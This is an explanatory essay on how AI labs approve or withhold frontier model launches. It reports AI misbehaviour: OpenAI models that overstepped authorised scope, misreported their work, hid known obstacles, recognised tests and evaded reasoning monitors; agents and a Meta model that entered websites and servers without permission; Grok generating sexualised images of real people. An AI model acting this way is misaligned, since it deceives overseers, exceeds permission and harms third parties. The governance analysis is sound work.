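The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported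 its actions.

These faults are worse together because someone who leaves an agent to work alone relies largely on its report to learn whether it has overstepped. When an agent oversteps more often and also reports less honestly, its oversteps are much harder to discover.

In 2025, after the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to treat a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise, since Jain says the company withheld the model because of how it behaved. None of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds covers deception as such. OpenAI has not said publicly that it was applying the 2025 promise.

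It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it, but neither the Associated Press nor Jackson said who made it or reported that Altman had overruled or accepted anyone's advice. OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's scores or how long the researchers had.

Withholding the model had drawbacks for OpenAI, which was holding its annual conference for software developers the next day. Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the model sound impressive, but he found signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which would make it an odd publicity stunt.

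OpenAI also had good business reasons to wait. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so the company still had a leading model to sell. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. OpenAI's president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Releasing a model known to overstep more than the last one would have been hard to defend.

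### How GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later

OpenAI said publicly that it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it tried to fix the failings. It also went ahead with a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October. The tests listed in the addendum include whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

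On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company charged 20% less for input and output than it had for GPT-6 Astra and advertised better results on professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

The safety results were mixed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI reported that the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was the first model that OpenAI released to the public after judging it High for AI self-improvement. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

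Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting the High rating, but he doubted that the new safeguards would be enough when they mattered. He also took the similar alignment scores as a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its actions, and then released a successor that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at disclosing obstacles. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". The fault may have been much smaller in the new model, OpenAI may have decided that it was tolerable once the model stopped overstepping its instructions, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard. Outsiders cannot tell which without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests.

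### The seven questions

| | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employed and paid the evaluators? | OpenAI, for the Preparedness team; outside experts also took part | OpenAI | OpenAI, for the researchers who raised concerns |
| Who could dismiss them? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who chose the questions and the time? | OpenAI; one week for the framework's tests | OpenAI; time unknown, and no test for sycophancy | OpenAI; time unknown |
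| What could they see? | The final model for a week, and earlier versions | The model itself, before launch | Unknown in detail |
| Who received the findings unedited? | The Safety Advisory Group, with little time to read them | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI, but staff told the press about the rush | OpenAI, which published a long post-mortem | OpenAI, but the press broke the story |
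| Could a finding stop the launch? | It could have led OpenAI to swap in an earlier version | The testers' doubts did not | Yes |

### Does the calendar decide, or can safety staff stop a launch?

The evidence that commercial timing drove OpenAI's launch decisions is strongest for 2024, when the company planned its tests of GPT-4o around the launch. Executives later cited the release schedule when employees warned them about weak security.

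The flattering update fits this reading less well, because nobody has shown that OpenAI was rushing to meet a date. OpenAI gave more weight to customers' reactions than to its own experts' doubts. That is a different kind of commercial influence, and a longer schedule would not remove it.

GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that timing doesn't always decide OpenAI's launches. OpenAI gave up a planned October release and accepted some embarrassment on the eve of its own conference. It had also delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in the year. If it cared only about dates, it would probably have released both models on time with extra filters and a reassuring system card.

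That still doesn't show that safety staff can stop a launch. The researchers raised concerns and the launch did not happen, but they may only have persuaded Altman, or he may already have wanted to wait because of the government websites and the White House meeting. Under OpenAI's written rules, safety staff can only make recommendations. Clear evidence of real power would be a case in which they objected, the chief executive wanted to go ahead, and the launch stopped anyway, but no such case is public.

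The kind of finding that OpenAI's leaders will act on has probably changed since 2024. In April 2025, they gave more weight to good numbers from a user trial than to testers' doubts about a model's behaviour. In September 2026, poor results on two behaviour tests were enough for them to cancel a flagship release, at a time when the company could wait. A harder test of this change would be a model with similar faults that OpenAI needed to catch up with a rival.

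## Anthropic's scaling officer, chief executive, board and trust

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chief executive Dario Amodei shares the launch decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI gives that decision to one person. Anthropic's board of directors oversees both executives. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint most of the directors.

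Anthropic held back new models in April 2026 and again that autumn. It announced both decisions without naming who made them.

### Who runs the tests

The teams that test Claude vary in how separate they are from the people who train and sell it. The Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. It began in Anthropic's policy department, and in March 2026 the company moved it into the Anthropic Institute, a research arm led by co-founder Jack Clark. Clark does not run training or sales, but he and the other founders benefit if the company does well.

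Alignment researchers, who study how Claude behaves, work much closer to the people training it. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch, became one of their leaders. A separate Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in its colleagues' arguments. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's first report on whether a model might sabotage the company from inside. The Safeguards team builds the filters against misuse and helps test them, so a bad result reflects badly on its own work.

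The line between building models and checking them has since become less clear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Those who test models will know where to look for faults, but they may be judging work they or their friends did a few months earlier.

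### Who approves a launch

Anthropic set out the basic procedure in October 2024, in version 2.0 of the policy. Staff wrote a report on what a model could do and, if it needed stronger protections, another on whether those protections worked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. Before going ahead with a model that needed the stronger protections, they had to share their decision and the reports with the board and the Trust. The directors and trustees had time to object, but the decision did not need their approval.

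Requiring two signatures helps only if the second person might refuse. When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its scaling policy, it appointed Jared Kaplan as scaling officer, replacing Sam McCandlish. Both are founders, and Kaplan is also the company's chief science officer. A founder is hard to bully, and Kaplan can read a technical report without help. But he also has a large stake in the company, and he is judging models that his own side of it produced.

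In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0, which introduced risk reports. In them, staff explain how much danger they think all the company's deployed models pose. Outsiders such as METR have reviewed some of the company's reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, each report assesses both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already make possible. If three rivals already sell models that can plan a cyberattack, a fourth such model may add little marginal risk even though the overall risk is high.

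The chief executive and the scaling officer still seem to control ordinary decisions. But when a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must also approve it. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, under which the Safety Advisory Group may take rivals' models into account without a special board vote.

Even so, a report may conclude that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, and Anthropic may proceed anyway. GovAI describes such a conclusion as a way for the company to signal the problem. It would be useful to legislators but would not delay the model.

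Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust may request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it picks and must brief the Trust regularly. OpenAI's framework gives its board no comparable say over who checks management's work.

### From a promise to pause to permission to pause

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, implicitly required Anthropic to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally.

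Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included this in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply, which defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic argued more fully in June that if one company stops alone, another leads the field and little else changes, so a credible slowdown needs several companies in several countries that can verify each other's compliance (Quartz, 2026).

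That is a reasonable objection to promising an indefinite halt. It is a weaker objection to promising not to release a particular model until its protections are good enough, because Anthropic would lose sales but could continue its research. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, which any company can do.

| | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
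|---|---|---|
| Main document | A report on each model that might need stronger protections | A risk report covering all deployed models |
| If protections fall behind | Anthropic must hold the model back | Anthropic may pause but has not promised to do so alone |
| The board | Told before a model needing stronger protections goes ahead | Must approve if the decision rests partly on marginal risk |
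| The Trust | Told at the same point | Must approve in the same case; can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| Staff who suspect a breach | Could report it anonymously | More ways to report, and informal inquiries |

The last row matters because employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken its own rules. Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already provided for anonymous reports. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy, a revised reporting and anti-retaliation policy took effect inside the company in February 2026 and was published in March (Anthropic, 2026). Staff can now ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is easier than accusing a colleague.

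Anthropic also disclosed breaches of its own in October 2024. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The weak technique is the more serious fault because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it decided for itself how much the missed deadline mattered and what the next one would be.

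Anthropic also narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The revised standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a company will rarely be caught breaking its own requirements if it can change them just before they apply.

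### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filing with the US securities regulator describes who controls the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust can appoint a majority of the directors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share. Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which takes charge only once enough founders have left. He thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so it may be better at spotting a badly run company than a dangerous model.

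The Trust can influence a launch in two ways. It can refuse its approval in the marginal-risk case, which is quick but narrow. It can also appoint directors who will stand up to management, which is a broader power but little use against a launch that is only days away.

The filing also allows the company to put profit first, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) pointed out. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, noted that it shows who can pause a release, and advised investors to check whether that authority would remain if the company missed a revenue target, though investors might prefer that it didn't. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own and would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI.

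### Asking the staff whether Claude could replace them

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which means being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it had, Anthropic would have to make a written case that it had identified and dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own.

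Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that high scores no longer distinguished a very useful assistant from a replacement for a person. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, described in the model's system card. None of the 16 believed that better tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They estimated that it had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They thought it still struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities and to understand the organisation's priorities when making trade-offs. Anthropic also followed up with respondents about their answers.

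Critics objected that the people doing the measuring had a stake in the result. Employees gain when the company does well, and a "yes" would have meant more work for their colleagues and perhaps a later launch. Nobody has shown that any of the 16 slanted an answer for this reason, and they might instead have been biased toward "yes", since people who build AI are often quick to believe in it. But a company cannot rule out the problem by surveying a larger number of its own employees.

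The survey was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random, a result of zero would be consistent with about one in six of their colleagues thinking the model could do the job. The survey is also only an indirect measure of what the model can do, which is what the threshold concerns. One person who manages a junior researcher may judge that better than 15 people who have never supervised one.

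A follow-up conversation can correct a misread question, which is valuable in a survey this small. But it is fair only if people who gave the convenient answer get the same questions as people who gave the awkward one. Otherwise, only the errors in one direction get corrected.

Asking staff was defensible because they had used the model on real research, with its interruptions and vague instructions, and no outsider had comparable experience. Their complaint about week-long tasks is more informative than a test score. Anthropic could have kept this advantage and reduced the bias by giving the same assignments to Opus 4.6 and to new recruits, then asking outside researchers to grade the results without knowing which came from the model.

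Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Writing one for Opus 4.6 was a sensible response to doubt, because Anthropic did some of the work the threshold would have required without deciding that the model had crossed it. But it published the report on 10 February, five days after releasing the model, so customers had the model before the public could read the argument.

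Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy and its threshold. The new threshold is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one. This avoids arguments about what counts as an entry-level researcher, but it may be no easier to measure. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees about their productivity, and the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Four times the output per person need not mean even twice the progress, so somebody at Anthropic will still have to make a judgement call.

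### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In testing it had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to several dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar.

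The evidence for this decision was much stronger than a staff survey, because the people who maintain a program can check whether a flaw in it is real.

In the system card, Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold Mythos. Its leaders chose to hold the model back, which was more than the policy required. However, the policy did not address the most dangerous thing about the company's most capable model, so less cautious managers could have released it without breaking the rules.

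Amodei later listed the delay among the steps Anthropic had taken for safety that cost it money. Mowshowitz agreed that the steps were expensive, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had compelled the company to act. He did not say whether Mythos was one of those cases.

The restriction was brief. By mid-June, Anthropic had released the model more widely and the White House had then shut it down, according to a timeline in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026). A temporary restriction can still do a lot of good if defenders use the time to repair their software. But Anthropic made both the April judgment that the model was too dangerous for the public and the later judgment that it no longer was, and the government disagreed with the second within weeks.

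### The pause announced on 30 November 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law to slow the most advanced AI development and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. Press reports ran several of these measures together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for instance, described the release as delayed for six weeks, but the passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, copied from the essay applies that figure to something else. Anthropic had taken three separate steps:

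- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. The pause lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Amodei gave no end date.
- **Internal use.** It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- **Training.** It put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. This was due to begin in November and will now begin in January at the earliest, so that Anthropic can better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

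Only the release pause is a launch decision. Anthropic's existing models remain on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The pause covers "general" release, so Anthropic could presumably still offer a new model to selected customers, as it did with Mythos.

Amodei's evidence was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not publish that standard or the classifiers' scores, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic ends the pause because the classifiers improved or because it lowered the standard.

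Amodei also did not say who made the decision. He wrote "we", which could mean himself and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, or a wider group. Employees may have had some influence. Six days earlier, Mills (2026) had reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about models still in development. But Amodei said that Anthropic had already paused the releases "recently", and nobody has shown that staff complaints prompted the pause.

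The pause was probably costly, because Anthropic was withholding new products from paying customers less than two weeks after becoming a public company. Its shares still rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that safer models would sell better.

Most criticism has concerned the delay in training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but estimated that postponing one training run by six weeks, while research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the model he used slightly underestimated this delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Amodei wrote that six weeks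 is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

These objections do not apply to the release pause. Keeping a model from the public does little to slow research, but it stops criminals from using the model through Anthropic's products, and such use is the risk the classifiers address. If the classifiers are as weak as Amodei suggests, waiting was the right decision even if it does not change the race between companies.

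### The seven questions

1. Who employs and pays the evaluators? Anthropic does. It has also brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who work for their own organisations.

2. Who can dismiss them? Management can dismiss the staff, though it has promised not to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach of the policy. It cannot dismiss the trustees, but the founders and employees together can overrule them.

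3. Who chooses the questions and the time allowed? Anthropic writes the thresholds, picks the tests and sets the schedule. It has changed all three.

4. What may they see? In-house testers can use a model for weeks on real work before the public knows it exists, as the Opus 4.6 survey illustrates.

5. Who receives the findings unedited? The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do. The Trust now gets regular briefings, which still depend on what management puts in them. It can work around a selective briefing by requesting an outside review.

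6. Who controls publication? Anthropic does. It publishes more of its reasoning than its policy once required, but what it released on Opus 4.6 was an "external-facing version" of the sabotage report, so a different one exists inside the company.

7. Can a finding delay or stop a launch? Yes. The weakness of the classifiers stopped one or more launches in autumn 2026. The testers themselves have no veto, and the board and the Trust must approve a launch only when the case for it rests partly on marginal risk.

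### Trusting people or trusting rules

The best argument for Anthropic's arrangement is its record in 2026. The company withheld a model that its policy allowed it to release, and later stopped general releases without waiting for an accident or a regulator. No written threshold covered Mythos, so it was more useful for executives to act on their own judgement than to follow a checklist. The Trust's power over outside reviewers also lets people with no financial stake check what management tells them.

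The argument against it, drawn from the same record, is that in both cases the protection depended on a few founders, who could choose differently under more pressure. They hold a majority of the votes, have withdrawn the promise to stop alone, and now have shareholders who expect growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei might be sincere but pointed out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and objected to leaving such decisions to him. Amodei writes of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The Trust is the body best placed to reach that conclusion before he does, but it has no general power to halt a launch and has not publicly been known to refuse one.

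## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI put their models into products that already have huge audiences, including Google Search, the Gemini app, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the social network X. At such companies, one group may review a model when the lab finishes it, and another may review each feature product teams build on it. The companies' safety frameworks mostly govern the model review, but the worst failures at Meta and xAI came from product features.

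### Who approves a Gemini model

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions the forum but does not name its members. It also describes separate reviews for the applications that use the models.

Several councils give advice. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews ethics and safety assessments, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and recommends precautions. By February 2026 there was also an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. This council discusses AI risk, but Google describes its work as advice on long-term questions, not on particular launches.

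Google's latest published safety framework appears to be version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to each level. If it has reached one, they add protections and estimate the remaining risk. For a critical level, they also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough to use. An "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

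Google does not identify this governance function in the framework. It could be the Launch Review forum, the Responsibility and Safety Council or someone else. OpenAI gives one man a great deal of power, but outsiders know who he is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that considered the update an improvement overall, called the three-sentence governance section "thin" and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

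When Google weighs the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider marginal risk, as Anthropic does. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework requires no extra approval when a decision rests partly on marginal risk. The governance function can also give a small number of trusted testers access to a model without the full capability assessment, if it judges the risk acceptable.

Whether internal deployment needs approval depends on the type of risk. For misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, the framework requires approval only for releases outside the company, because Google thinks background checks and access limits deal with the risk from its own employees. For models that might greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control, the governance function must also approve "high-risk internal deployments". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan,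 2025) had earlier announced that safety case reviews would extend to large internal deployments. Risk is a better test than size, since a model that five engineers run with access to the training systems may be more dangerous than one that thousands of people use to write emails. But Google judges which uses are high-risk, and it can keep developing a model without this approval.

Google also relies on its own experience to judge how far AI can replace its researchers, and may consider its rate of progress as well as test results. One critical level is reached when a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of the work. As with Anthropic's staff survey, the evidence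 comes from people who work for the company that wants to launch the model. A record of how fast a lab has moved is harder to slant than an opinion about a model, but it can't show an acceleration until one has begun.

### Moving the risk team to global affairs

In April 2024, Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. A reorganisation in early September 2026 was to move around 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI out of DeepMind and into Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

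The Wall Street Journal first reported the story after seeing an internal email and message board discussions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the Journal's report. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared they would lose access to the Gemini developers' work and so no longer know which questions to ask. Google refused several members' requests to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind. The company replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on its models and products.

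Testers can be more independent when they work apart from developers, but these testers moved to a department whose job includes defending Google to governments. A report that Gemini helps people make nerve gas would be awkward for that department as well as for the developers. The team may have lost some of its knowledge of the models without gaining much independence.

DeepMind is becoming less separate from Google. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the lab and is also Google's chief AI architect, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence.

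Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees in April of that year that the lab must move faster, Cai (2026) reported for Reuters in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Google still delayed its next flagship model by two months because internal tests showed that the model lagged behind competitors. No public case shows Google holding back a competitive model because of a safety finding.

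### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it free to use in the Gemini app within days, but did not publish a model card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google used the term to mean a limited release to collect feedback and improve the model before the full launch. That would be a reasonable excuse for a trial with a few hundred users, but it is much weaker for a model that anyone with a Google account could try, because the danger to the public depends on who can use a model rather than on what the company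 calls the release.

A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had finished its internal safety tests before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". If so, Google ran the tests but failed to disclose them, and outsiders had no way to check the spokesperson's claim.

The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, when Google began offering essentially the same model as a "preview". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called the six-page card's information on safety testing "meager". Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a longer technical report would follow once it had made the final version fully available. The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

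Google's practice has improved since then. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate account of how the model performed against each critical level. Google also named outside organisations that had tested the model or had early access, including Apollo Research and UK AISI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gave less detail and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's limitations and evaluation methods. This avoids repetition in a small update, but readers have to trust that little has changed.

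Google first released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) followed on 13 October and set out Google's approach to the model's safety. The full safety report runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on outside testing and on whether the model might deliberately underperform in evaluations. A two-week delay matters less when only a few vetted partners have the model. Some of this disclosure may be due to new laws that require large developers to publish such information, rather than to the criticism in 2025.

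### Who decides at Meta

Under the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide whether a model is ready to launch. The Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, who joined in June 2025 when Meta bought 49% of his company, Scale AI, for more than $14 billion. He "drives AI decisions at Meta", according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*.

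Staff first test a version of the model without its protections for risks involving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The two executives then rate the model's risk as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". If the rating is high, Meta may deploy the model only after protections have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If the rating is critical, Meta must also reduce the risk before continuing development. Product teams, research teams and other reviewers assess the remaining risk, and an executive approves the launch or asks for more tests or protections.

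Meta describes that last step in two ways. In one passage, the Chief AI Officer *or* the Director can approve a model. In another, the Director manages deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The first would let Wang approve a model that the Director wanted to refuse, while the second would require Wang to agree to every launch. The Director works under Wang, who also leads model development. The framework gives the Director no way to take a disagreement over a launch to Meta's board, which oversees compliance in general.

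The arrangements for whistleblowers have a similar weakness. Meta was still developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, with protection against retaliation. Every report would ultimately reach the internal governance team, the Director and Wang, the Chief AI Officer, so an employee who thinks Wang approved a dangerous model would be complaining partly to him.

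Meta's promises about publication are unusually detailed. It says its reports on new models will cover how long testers had, what access they got, which undesirable behaviours training had encouraged and why Meta removed any passages. These details, among others, remain unknown for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Meta announced the framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It released a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark, at the same time, so outsiders first saw the new rules when a model already existed.

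Meta has also committed to regularly assessing the risk from internal use and giving the authorities a summary "as appropriate". This matters because a Meta model was among those that broke into other companies' servers in the summer of 2026.

### Automated reviews and chatbot rules

Meta's framework covers only catastrophes that would be immediate or irreversible. Most risks of adding a chatbot to Instagram fall outside it, so the company considers them in its ordinary reviews of new products.

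In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of those risk reviews. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached billions of users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. Human review would no longer be the default. According to NPR, Meta was considering automation even for sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people.

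Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. There is a good case for that, because reviewers who spend less time on minor changes, such as the colour of a button, have more time for products such as a chatbot aimed at teenagers. But somebody has to decide which changes are low-risk, and if that decision depends on a form filled in by the team that wants to launch, the team can leave out dangers it doesn't recognise. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy.

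Human review has also failed at Meta. In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", produce false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist.

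Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. He did not explain how several departments had approved them. Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages closely, or perhaps each department assumed that another had dealt with the difficult examples. In either case, more signatures would not have helped, but the error might have been prevented by one person with clear responsibility for children's safety and the power to refuse approval.

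Meta has since promised to publish a "model spec" that describes how each frontier model should behave, including when it should refuse a request, and to report how well the model follows it. If the spec is detailed enough to cover conversations with children, outsiders will be able to object to a bad rule without waiting for a leak. A spec that contained only a general commitment to honesty and reasonable care would not have revealed the 2025 rules.

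### xAI and the Grok images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models and builds them into X. It published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 that concentrates on malicious use, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control. The framework relies on "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers, but does not name them publicly or make clear who approves a launch.

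Some of xAI's thresholds were specific. For example, it would accept a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. This is a very low standard for honesty, but outsiders can check whether xAI has kept to it, which they can't do with Google's "acceptable level" of risk.

The Washington Post reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. CNN reported that three people with safety responsibilities left the company shortly before the Grok scandal of January 2026. They included the head of product safety and the person who led safety work on the later stages of training.

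In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or with less clothing. Grok often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of images to estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had generated. That does not contradict the estimate, which also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear.

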